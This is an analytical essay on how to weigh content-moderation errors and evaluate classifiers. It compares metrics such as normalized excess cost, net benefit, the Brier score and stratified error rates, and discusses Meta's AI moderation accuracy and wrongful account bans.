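In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, a $100 payment if it is above 15% and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. Posts also differ in severity, so a possible death threat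 needs a lower threshold than a possible swear word.

*Instance-Level Costs* mostly avoids this problem by assumption. For data with several annotators, it derives the cost of an error from the margin of the vote, so an error on an evenly split comment has zero cost. That is correct only if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The paper does allow external costs, such as legal liability, to replace or supplement the votes.

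### Where the costs come from

One objection is that the 20 and the 1 are made up, since nobody knows how to weigh silencing a speaker against frightening a reader. In *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek likens this to comparing "the length of a line with the weight of a rock", but she argues that platforms can't avoid it, because some error is certain at their scale and they have to choose which kind to prefer.

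Acting on cases above a probability t makes sense only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A platform that removes posts only when it is 90% sure is treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss. The clinicians who proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for ovarian tumours were in effect treating a missed cancer as between 19 and 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery. A rough estimate of this ratio is often good enough. If a miss is somewhere between 5 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold p* lies between 17% and 2%, and the evenly split case calls for action throughout that range.

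American free speech law has traditionally treated false positives as very serious errors. Douek quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who summed up First Amendment doctrine as the principle "that false-positives are not to be tolerated". In the formula, this pushes p* towards 100%. Douek argues that the large platforms have moved away from this approach and now weigh speech against other interests. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, for instance, they sent moderators home and relied more on automation. They expected more mistakes, but judged that bad moderation would do less damage than none.

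False alarms can do harm even when the material being screened for is extremely harmful. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers its customers a tool that checks images against a database of known child abuse material. Cloudflare warned that large numbers of false matches could waste limited resources and overwhelm the people who handle reports, and Douek notes that this can make it harder to pursue real cases. Cloudflare let each customer choose how similar an image had to be to a known one before the tool flagged it.

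The harm from a mistake also depends on what happens after the decision. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post but can't undo an assault that followed a threat it missed. If quick appeals halved the average harm of a wrongful removal in the example above, p* would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%. For appeals to help, people have to file them and the platform has to answer in time, such as by restoring an invitation to a protest before the protest takes place. The harm also depends on who is affected. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, guidance from a professional association for trust and safety workers, contrasts wrongly banning someone who has been inactive for years with wrongly banning a major company that depends on the platform every day.

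Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. One credit dataset came with a cost of 1 for refusing a loan to a good customer and 0 for refusing one to a bad customer, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A platform would make a similar mistake if it counted the harm of a threat both as a cost of leaving it up and as a benefit of removing it. That would double C_FN and roughly halve the threshold.

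Even when people agree on how serious each kind of error is, it isn't obvious whether a platform should prefer a classifier that flags too much or one that flags too little. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, includes two older open models that make opposite kinds of errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless content and missed 54% of harmful content. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items.

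| Harmful items | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Total cost, Llama-3.1-8B | Total cost, OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 465 | 320 |
| 500 | 20 | 1,225 | 5,450 |
| 20 | 20 | 865 | 314 |

If misses are 20 times as bad as false alarms, the model that flags nearly everything is much better when half of the items are harmful, but worse when only 2% are, because it raises so many false alarms. Even if a low threshold justifies acting on a case with a 10% probability of harm, the classifier should still be able to distinguish that case from one with a probability of 0.1%.

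### Low regret can go with great harm

Regret measures how much worse a decision was than the best one available. It leaves out the harm that remains after the best decision. Suppose a post is equally likely to be a real threat or an urgent warning from a witness, and that either error would do 20 units of harm. Leaving the post up and removing it each have an expected harm of 10. The regret is zero whichever the platform chooses, even though the expected harm is large.

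For any given harms from the two kinds of error, the expected harm of the best decision is highest at p*, where the two options are equally good and regret is therefore zero. This explains much of the disagreement about borderline errors. People who call them cheap are judging how well the classifier chose, while people who call them costly are thinking of what happens to those affected, and both can be right about the same post. Choosing more carefully between the same two options won't reduce the harm at p*, so the platform needs either more information or another option.

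A warning label is one such option. If a label prevents half of the harm from a harmful post and has a cost of 0.1 on a harmless one, then under the earlier costs of 20 and 1 it is the best choice for any post with a probability of harm between about 1% and 8%. At 4.8%, it cuts the expected cost from 0.95 to 0.57. Douek notes that such half-measures look like a lack of conviction to anyone who thinks a post either breaks the rules or doesn't. They make more sense if the response is supposed to be proportionate to the risk.

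Gomez and colleagues object to choosing at random even when both options are equally good in expectation, and say this is roughly what platforms already do. They trained the same toxicity model 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that did about as well as a published reference model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34% of the test texts. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. They argue that it violates the writer's rights even if the outcome happens to be correct, because a restriction on speech needs a reason.

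The comparison overstates how random the decisions were. If a fair coin toss had determined every version's decision on 34% of the texts, two versions picked at random would have disagreed on 17% of all texts. They actually disagreed on 8.3%, so most versions usually agreed and a few differed. The test sets were also deliberately difficult. Conflicts were more common on texts where human annotators had disagreed, but they also occurred on texts the annotators had judged unanimously, where a random outcome can't be excused on the grounds that either decision was defensible.

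Douek responds to the argument from individual rights by arguing that no legal system guarantees anyone an accurate decision, and that a system designed with its errors in mind will probably make fewer of them. She has the better case on where to set the threshold. Leaving a harmful post up wrongs its target and removing a harmless one wrongs its author, so a right not to suffer undue harm protects both people and can't settle which threshold to choose. That right does give people a claim to an explanation and an appeal, which a calculation of regret would not.

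### Votes are not probabilities of harm

The calculation requires the probability that a case is harmful. The share of annotators who called it toxic doesn't measure this. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, that suggests about 60% of people would, but it doesn't mean the comment has a 60% chance of hurting someone.

The share of annotators who call a comment toxic can overstate how many think it should be removed. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes research in which people often found a comment objectionable but not harmful enough to remove. An annotator who is asked only whether a comment is toxic cannot make this distinction.

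The share of annotators who vote "toxic" can also understate the likely harm. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the people a comment demeans may be a small fraction of the annotators. If one annotator in ten belongs to that group and recognises a coded insult that the others miss, only 10% vote "toxic" and the majority label is "not toxic", though the comment may be almost certain to hurt the people it is about.

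Fleisig and colleagues tested whether a model could predict such differences. They used Kumar and colleagues' survey data, in which five people rated each comment from 0 to 4, and trained a model to predict each person's rating. Given only the text, the model was off by 0.88 points on average. When it also had the person's demographic details and answers about their experiences online, the error fell to 0.69. A second model identified the group a comment targeted, so the two together could estimate how members of that group would rate it.

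The result shows that some disagreement is related to people's backgrounds, but not that the targeted group is right. Fleisig and colleagues argue for that separately, because the group's members suffer the harm and usually know most about it. Asking people is also still better than predicting their answers, since the predictions are off by an average of 0.69 points. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the targeted communities. They add that repeated exposure to hatred against one's own group is harmful, so the work should be voluntary and properly paid, with mental health support.

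The vote share does fit the formula in one situation, when the harm is the offence itself and the annotators resemble the audience. A 60% vote then means that about 60% of readers will be offended. The harm to them is certain, and the formula compares it with the loss to the other 40% if the comment is removed. Even then, the formula counts every offended reader equally, whether they are deeply distressed or mildly annoyed.

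### Errors that fall on the same people

Adding up the harm from errors also ignores who bears it. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 borderline posts in a month. If they belong to 1,000 different people, each loses one post and may hardly notice. If they all belong to 50 members of one community, each loses 20 and may well stop posting. A fixed C_FP gives the same total in both cases. The twentieth removal probably does more damage than the first, so that total understates the harm when errors are concentrated.

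There is some evidence that mistakes on borderline cases fall more heavily on some groups than others. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, by Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, surveyed people about their experiences of moderation. According to Haimson's summary, the posts that transgender and Black participants lost were often about their identity, and usually either followed the rules or fell into a gray area. One Black participant lost a post about anti-racism because it mentioned white people in a way that the platform took as hateful. Conservative participants also reported removals, but mostly of posts that did break the rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. These are participants' own accounts, so they can't establish how often the platforms were wrong about each group.

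Gomez and colleagues found smaller differences between groups. The 35 versions of their main model gave conflicting decisions on about 35% of texts targeting LGBTQ people and about 30% of texts targeting women or men. They regard any such gap as discrimination, whatever its cause. A conflicting decision can mean either that a harmless post about a group is removed or that an attack on it stays up, so these figures alone don't show how the groups are harmed.

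*Instance-Level Costs* recognises that its approach could make this worse. Annotators may disagree about posts by or about a minority simply because few of them know its language and customs. Discounting errors on contested posts then means discounting errors that affect that minority. The paper recommends reporting who the annotators were and checking whether low agreement correlates with membership of a particular group.

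That check matters even when each error has little regret. If a community's posts containing reclaimed slurs all score just above the threshold, the classifier will remove every one, and the close decisions will all go against the same people.

### Volume, and signs of a broken system

Small regrets add up when a platform makes many borderline mistakes. If missing a harmful post is weighted 20 and removing a harmless one is weighted 1, removing a post with a 4% probability of harm is a mistake with a regret of only 0.16. But a platform that sets its threshold slightly too low and removes 100,000 such posts a day accumulates a daily regret of 16,000, about the same as leaving up 840 posts that each have a 95% probability of harm. A harmful borderline post that is missed can also do more harm than its wording suggests, because posts that come close to breaking the rules may reach more people.

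An error on a clear-cut case can be a sign that something is wrong with the classifier. Suppose a working classifier errs on 1% of clear-cut cases and 40% of borderline ones, and a broken one errs on 30% and 50%. An error on a randomly chosen clear-cut case is then 30 times as likely if the classifier is broken. An error on a randomly chosen borderline case is only 1.25 times as likely, so it is almost no evidence either way. Clear-cut errors are therefore worth investigating first, even when they do little harm, because whatever caused an obviously wrong removal may also be causing misses that nobody has noticed.

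The cases that reach the news aren't randomly chosen, though. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. Even if only one in a thousand of those actions had been plainly wrong, journalists would have had about 1,100 such mistakes to find every day. Douek therefore thinks that people outraged by single mistakes are asking the wrong question, and should ask how often mistakes happen.

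She also warns that platforms can use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In 2020, a militia used a Facebook event to call on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Facebook left it up, and Mark Zuckerberg later called this an "operational mistake". It then emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all the event reports Facebook received that day. Without those figures, the mistake would look like one overlooked event among millions, the kind of error any large system will make.

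## Which metrics weigh errors by their cost?

Comparing two classifiers means adding up their errors, weighted by how much each one matters. Accuracy does this in the simplest way, by giving every error the same weight, and many researchers settle for that. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to identify the metrics reported in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy. At the third, which specialises in health, ROC AUC was more common than accuracy.

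Accuracy is the right measure if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm and no case matters more than another. The alternative metrics drop at least one of those assumptions.

### Normalized excess cost

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, by Kabir Kang and Stephen Mussmann (2026), gives each case its own cost. Let Δ be how much better it would be to flag a case than to leave it alone. The classifier should flag the case if Δ is positive and leave it alone if Δ is negative. The size of Δ, written |Δ|, is the regret of the wrong decision. Normalized excess cost (NEC) is the cost of a classifier's errors divided by the cost of getting every case wrong:

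NEC = (sum of |Δ| over the cases it got wrong) / (sum of |Δ| over all cases)

If every case has the same |Δ|, NEC equals the error rate. Random guessing scores 50% on average under both measures.

The difficulty is finding Δ when nobody has recorded what a mistake costs. Kang and Mussmann suggest three sources. If several annotators have labelled each case, they take the logarithm of the odds of the vote, after adding one vote to each side so that a unanimous vote doesn't produce an infinite cost:

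Δ = ln((votes to flag + 1) / (votes not to flag + 1))

With ten annotators, the costs are as follows.

| Vote | Cost of an error | Relative to a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 2.40 | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| 8 to 2 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 0 |

The cost also depends on how many annotators voted. A comment that all four of its annotators called toxic has a cost of 1.61, the same as one with a nine-to-one vote. That makes sense if the cost measures confidence in the label, since four votes are weaker evidence than ten, but less sense if it measures harm, because a threat doesn't become less serious when fewer annotators read it.

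When a label comes from a numerical cut-off, Δ is the distance from the cut-off. If the cut-off for high blood pressure is 130, missing someone with a reading of 170 gets a penalty of 40, and missing someone with a reading of 131 gets a penalty of 1. Wrongly flagging someone with a reading of 100 also gets the same penalty as missing someone with a reading of 160, and many doctors would probably disagree with that.

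The third source is a single annotator's rating of how clear the case is. On a seven-point scale, Δ is the rating's distance from the midpoint.

### What the experiments found

Kang and Mussmann tested the metric on four real datasets and one artificial one. The table gives the results for simple models, which for text and images are linear classifiers on fixed features.

| Task | Source of costs | Error rate | NEC | Error rate divided by NEC |
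|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in 1.8 million Jigsaw comments | Annotators' votes | 5.3% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| Injuries in 8,040 images of turkeys | Annotators' votes | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| High blood pressure in 7,455 health survey records | Distance from 130 | 21.7% | 14.8% | 1.5 |
| Wild or cultivated plants in 9,956 images | Ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.7% | 10.4% | 1.1 |
| Artificial data | Distance from the boundary | 4.6% | 0.5% | 9.1 |

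The last column shows how much lower the average cost was for errors than for all cases. On the Jigsaw comments, the average error cost a third as much as the average comment. At most a third of the errors can therefore have been on comments of average cost or more, so most errors fell on the more contested comments. For the plants, the average error cost 89% as much as the average image, so there is little sign that errors were concentrated on contested images. Errors on the artificial data cost so much less than average because Kang and Mussmann generated the costs almost entirely from features available to the classifier, and its errors fell close to the decision boundary.

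The NEC depends on the formula used to turn votes into costs. Kang and Mussmann also tried a formula based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Under it, an error on a comment with a six-to-four vote costs about 3% as much as an error on a unanimous one, instead of 14%. The NEC on Jigsaw fell from 1.8% to 0.9% for the same classifier decisions, though the ranking of the models barely changed. An NEC is therefore hard to interpret without its cost formula, and comparing NECs from studies that use different formulas is meaningless.

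Training on the costs did not reliably lower NEC. Giving costly examples more weight cut NEC by 14.5% on the turkey images, raised it by 6.6% on the plant images and made little difference on the other two real datasets. Kang and Mussmann also tried sampling costly examples more often, training only on the costliest ones, predicting Δ directly, and several older methods, but none gave a consistent gain. They suggest that cost-weighted training works only if a model can predict the costs from its input. A simpler reason may be that minimising errors and minimising NEC rarely conflict. A classifier minimises errors by flagging a case when Δ is more likely to be positive than negative, and minimises NEC by flagging it when the average value of Δ is positive, and both conditions usually hold together.

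Focal loss, which emphasizes hard examples by reducing the weight of those the model already classifies confidently, did much worse than standard training. At its stronger settings, NEC rose to between 82% and 97% on the real datasets because the models predicted the same class for almost every case. Kang and Mussmann attribute this to the method's neglect of unanimous examples, which carry most of the cost. However, the result looks more like failed training than evidence about costs, because a model that gives nearly every case the same answer and is nearly always wrong would also have a very high unweighted error rate.

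The NECs of flagging everything and flagging nothing add up to 100%, because every case is wrong under exactly one of those policies. In the Jigsaw results, the collapsed model's NEC of 97% therefore implies that flagging nothing would score about 3%. The simple classifier removed only about a third of the cost of having no moderation, although its score of 1.8% is far below the 50% that guessing would get. A classifier built on features from the language model RoBERTa scored 3.3% before fine-tuning, so it was probably worse than no classifier.

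### When does NEC change the verdict?

In these experiments, NEC and the error rate ranked models in nearly the same order. Kang and Mussmann measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two metrics put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, and found values of about 0.95 to 0.98. However, they mostly compared variants of similar models trained on the same data. The rankings might differ more for systems as different as the encoders and large language models that Bazaid and Zubiaga compared.

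NEC correlated very weakly with metrics that emphasise rare classes. On Jigsaw, its correlation with F2, a version of F1 that favours recall over precision, was only 0.02 (both expressed so that lower is better). Kang and Mussmann warn that a model can achieve a near-optimal F2 while making many costly errors. A classifier can also have a very low NEC and still miss much of the toxicity, because toxic comments in the dataset carry only about 3% of the total cost. They are rare, and annotators tend to be less unanimous about them. If a platform considers a miss worse than a false alarm, F2 may better match its priorities.

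Classifiers A and B each made 1,302 errors in the earlier example, but how they compare depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of error. Suppose an error on a clear-cut post, whether a miss or a false alarm, has a weight of 1, while the weight of an error on a borderline post varies.

| Cost of a borderline error | NEC of A | NEC of B | NEC of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 1.01% | 1.23% |
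| 1 | 1.30% | 1.30% | 2.00% |
| 3 | 3.30% | 1.98% | 3.77% |

A makes 700 fewer errors than B on clear-cut posts and 700 more on borderline ones, so their ranking reverses at the point where both kinds of error are weighted equally. If borderline errors are given little weight, A is much better and B hardly improves on having no classifier. If they are given three times the weight of clear-cut ones, B is better and A achieves little. The platform has to choose which row to use, because the formula doesn't determine the weights.

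Costs based on votes always favour A, because they assign zero cost to errors on evenly split posts. A platform that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm can instead set Δ to the expected cost of leaving a post up minus the expected cost of removing it. For a post with a 40% probability of harm, Δ is then 7.4, so the platform should flag it. The vote-based formula would treat a post with four votes out of ten for harm as harmless and count its removal as a small error. Basing Δ on expected costs is more defensible, but it requires the probability of harm, and the share of votes is a poor substitute.

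Ratings by a language model are also a poor substitute for votes. Kang and Mussmann compared such ratings with human votes on 500 Jigsaw comments. The labels agreed 72.6% of the time, but the rank correlation between the two sets of costs was only 0.087, compared with 0.249 on 300 turkey images. *STABLEVAL* (2026) cites studies in which language models often failed to reproduce patterns of human disagreement, especially on tasks that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites one that found partial agreement. The result for plants therefore shows that the classifier's errors weren't concentrated on images Gemini rated as uncertain, but botanists might disagree about different images.

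Kang and Mussmann warn that low costs may excuse failures on marginalised groups, and that a unanimous vote can reflect a bias all the annotators share. NEC would give such a vote the highest possible cost, so it would penalise a classifier most for departing from that bias.

### Different costs for misses and false alarms

A simpler approach ignores differences between cases and sets one cost for a miss and another for a false alarm. If FN is the number of false negatives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of cases, the average cost per case is:

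expected cost = (C_FN × FN + C_FP × FP) / n

*No Need for Ad-hoc Substitutes* (2025) argues that expected cost is more general and easier to interpret than popular alternatives such as F1 and its variants. The paper calls it surprising that machine learning researchers rarely use expected cost in its general form.

ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms among 894 women at its usual threshold of 10%. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery, the expected cost is (9 × 20 + 164) / 894, or 0.38. Van Calster and colleagues found that a threshold of 6% would have reduced this to 0.35, although 10% should be the best threshold for that weighting. The lower threshold did better because ADNEX underestimated the risk in this group, where 23% more women had cancer than it predicted, so many women whose true risk was above 10%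 got an estimate below 10%.

Most of the familiar metrics worsened when Van Calster and colleagues corrected that underestimate by adjusting the model's probabilities to fit the data better. Recall rose, but accuracy and F1 fell markedly. The higher estimates put more women over the 10% threshold, and the additional false alarms outnumbered the additional cancers found. That lowers accuracy, even though the 10% threshold means that doctors are willing to accept nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer.

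A performance measure is proper if a model can't, on average, score better by moving away from the true probabilities. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) reviewed 32 measures and found that all the classification measures, including accuracy and F1, are improper at most thresholds that matter in medicine. It recommends ROC AUC, a plot comparing predicted with observed risks, a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit.

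### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced net benefit as a way of evaluating medical models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It uses the fact that a threshold implies a cost ratio. If TP is the number of true positives and t is the threshold, then:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. For ADNEX, the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation to working out a profit in one currency when the expenses are in another. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so 0.44 is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no false positives.

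That number means little unless it is compared with the net benefit of not using the model. Giving no woman advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0, and giving it to all women has a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half had cancer. ADNEX's advantage over surgery for all is 0.014. At an exchange rate of nine false positives per true positive, that is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers.

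A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, with one line for each model and one for each of the two default policies. The option with the highest line at a given threshold is the best one there. Clinicians who disagree about the threshold can still agree on the model if its line is highest over the whole range they consider reasonable, as ADNEX's is from 5% to 40%.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a classifier beats flagging nothing if its precision is above the threshold t, and beats flagging everything if the share of positives among the unflagged cases is below t. Classifiers A and B both have a precision of 65.3%, and 0.5% of the posts they leave up are violations, so both are worth using at any threshold between 0.5% and 65%. Above 65%, where a wrongful removal is more than 1.9 times as bad as a miss, the platform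 would do less harm by flagging nothing than by using either classifier, even though both are 98.7% accurate.

Net benefit makes it easy to debate the cost ratio openly, but Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary if the threshold doesn't reflect the actual harms and benefits of the decision. A platform that chose its threshold to keep the number of removals manageable can't infer its moral priorities from a decision curve. Net benefit also gives every true positive the same value, so catching a death threat counts the same as catching an insult. And because A and B have the same four counts, they have the same expected cost and the same net benefit at every threshold.

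### The Brier score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, evaluates the predicted probabilities instead of the decisions. If pᵢ is the predicted probability for case i, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, the score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1 / n) × sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. On average, a prediction that is off by ε from the true probability adds ε² to the score. Predicting 45% when the true probability is 55% adds only 0.01, while predicting 2% when it is 98% adds 0.92. The Brier score therefore penalizes small errors near the middle lightly and confident mistakes heavily, much as NEC does, but doesn't need a separate cost for each case.

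Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, point out two weaknesses of the Brier score. If a classifier answers only yes or no, its predictions are 1 and 0, and the score is just the error rate, so A and B would both score 0.013. The score can also favour the wrong test when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Their example is a hypothetical disease that 20% of patients have and that is easy to cure but fatal if missed. The table shows the results of two tests for 1,000 patients.

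| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 400 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.098 | 0.169 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The sensitive test prevents 90 misses but adds 360 false alarms, so it is better whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is clearly that much worse when the disease is fatal and the treatment is harmless, yet the specific test gets the better Brier score.

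Flores and colleagues accept the example but draw a different conclusion. They show that the Brier score is proportional to a model's average regret over all possible cost ratios, with thresholds from 0% to 100% counting equally. Accuracy reflects regret only at 50%, and net benefit only at the threshold the user picks. On this view, the Brier score is flawed because it includes thresholds no doctor would use. Predicting 60% for a woman whose true risk is 90% adds 0.09 to the score, though she would have advanced surgery at any threshold from 5% to 40%. Predicting 5% for a woman whose true risk is 15% adds only 0.01, though the error could change the decision.

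Their solution is to average only over a plausible range from a to b. Before computing the score, one raises every prediction below a to a and lowers every prediction above b to b. Writing p* and y* for predictions and outcomes adjusted in this way, the bounded score is proportional to:

average of (y − p*)² − average of (y − y*)²

The second term removes the part of the score that even perfect predictions would get after the adjustment. A platform that considers a miss 5 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm would use a range of about 2% to 17%.

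Changing the range of thresholds that a metric covers can reverse a ranking of models. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, for which guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. The model they had tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Over the range relevant to treatment, it had the best score, at 0.00055 against 0.00066. The comparison used a single dataset.

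Even the best possible predictions get a bad Brier score on a test set full of borderline cases. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026), Hoessly calculates that perfect predictions score 0.25 on average if every case has a true probability of 50%, and 0 if every outcome is certain. If one toxicity classifier were scored on contested comments and another on ordinary traffic, the gap between their scores would therefore reflect the difference in comments more than the difference in classifiers.

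### Error rates by stratum

The simplest alternative is to report how often a classifier errs on each kind of case and let readers weigh the errors themselves. At a minimum, this means reporting misses and false alarms separately. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 news comments, 316 of them toxic, and counted 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. It took the similar counts as evidence that the model did not lean towards removing too much or too little. But the classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. Its accuracy was 94%, only two percentage points higher than it would have been if the classifier had flagged nothing.

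Herrmann and colleagues summarise this imbalance by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of harmful items that the classifier missed. Here the difference is about 35 percentage points, so the model misses harmful comments at a much higher rate than it flags harmless ones. The difference is 25 points for both A and B, so to distinguish them we also have to separate clear-cut from borderline posts. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does something similar by evaluating models separately on items on which annotators agreed and items on which they disagreed.

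Once the error rates are known for each stratum, anyone can calculate the total cost:

total cost = sum over strata of (number of cases × error rate × cost per error)

If one classifier has a lower error rate in every stratum, it is better whatever the costs. Otherwise, the formula shows which disagreements about costs matter. Suppose a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, which gives both A and B a total of 10,992. If missing a borderline violation is only half as bad as missing a clear one, the totals become 5,992 for A and 8,992 for B. If instead wrongly removing a borderline post is three times as bad as removing a plainly harmless one, perhaps because such removals keep hitting the same community, the totals become 12,192 for A and 11,392 for B. If both are true, A has the lower total, 7,192 compared with 9,392 for B. At these costs, the platform should spend more time working out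 how bad it is to miss a borderline violation than how bad it is to remove a borderline harmless post.

Each stratum must also count in proportion to its share of real traffic. Test sets often contain far more violations and borderline posts than real traffic does, because a random sample would include too few to study. On a test set with 1,000 posts from each of the four strata, A would make 812 errors and B about 616, so B would seem clearly better, although both make the same number of errors on real traffic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) corrects for such differences by weighting each class by its share in real use divided by its share in the test set. The same correction works for strata. Clearly harmless posts make up 96% of traffic but 25% of this test set, so each one gets a weight of 3.84, and each borderline violation gets a weight of 0.04. The correction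 assumes that the test posts in each stratum resemble the real ones, so it fails if, for example, the borderline test posts are all about last year's election.

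## Where do moderation errors fall on social platforms?

Platforms mostly publish average error rates, although they could publish them by stratum. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that these systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both accounts. The disagreement matters because large language models already handle about half of the requests that used to go to human moderators, and Meta plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

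Both accounts could be true. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers and an AI system each judge the same 100,000 posts, and judging a tenth of them depends on nuance or local knowledge.

| Posts | Mistakes by humans | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 straightforward | 2,700 (3%) | 1,350 (1.5%) |
| 10,000 that depend on nuance | 2,300 (23%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| All 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,350 |

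The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 30% more on difficult posts, so an employee who handles complaints about those posts would see the service getting worse. Employees could get the same impression even if the AI were better on every kind of post, because they mostly hear about wrong decisions. They also say that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed, which would leave more people complaining even if there were fewer mistakes.

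Testing which explanation is right would require error rates by language and difficulty, for the AI and the reviewers on the same posts. It would also require knowing what Meta counts as a mistake, who decides, and how serious the missed violations are. Meta has published little of this. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) compares the company's AI with its most experienced reviewers, but gives results only for scams, impersonation and adult sexual solicitation. For solicitation, the AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Irony and in-group language probably matter less there than in hate speech, so the result doesn't resolve the employees' complaint. Meta (2026) also announced that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but gave no error rate for any of those languages.

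### How often Meta's removals are wrong

Meta first published a global precision figure in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta reported that precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, which means about one in eleven removals on Facebook was wrong.

The same errors look much rarer as a share of all content than as a share of removals. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, when its precision was a little over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. The 0.1% is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, very few of which anyone would have considered removing.

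The claimed improvement from the new AI systems also looks smaller when expressed as precision. If human reviewers have a precision of 91%, they make 9 wrong removals for every 91 correct ones. An AI system that made 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrong ones would have a precision of about 93%, so about one removal in 14 would still be wrong. This assumes that Meta's "mistakes" are wrongful removals, which its statement doesn't make clear.

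Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates the precision of its moderation. Its staff label a sample of the content Meta has acted on as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree, so the final figure doesn't show which items they disagreed on. Meta could show how many of its apparent errors are borderline by publishing how often it needed the third person and which way the votes went. Precision also leaves out the violations that Meta missed.

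### Wrongful account bans

A wrongful ban usually does far more harm than the wrongful removal of a post. In *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts*, Constantin (2026) recounts several cases from a *New York Times* investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until March, when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for breaking its rules on fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over.

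People who knew the facts would probably agree about both cases. But Meta says that its older tools banned all five of the accounts the *Times* asked about. If so, those bans are not evidence about the newer systems. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The signature count reflects how widespread the anger is, but it doesn't measure how many of the bans were wrong.

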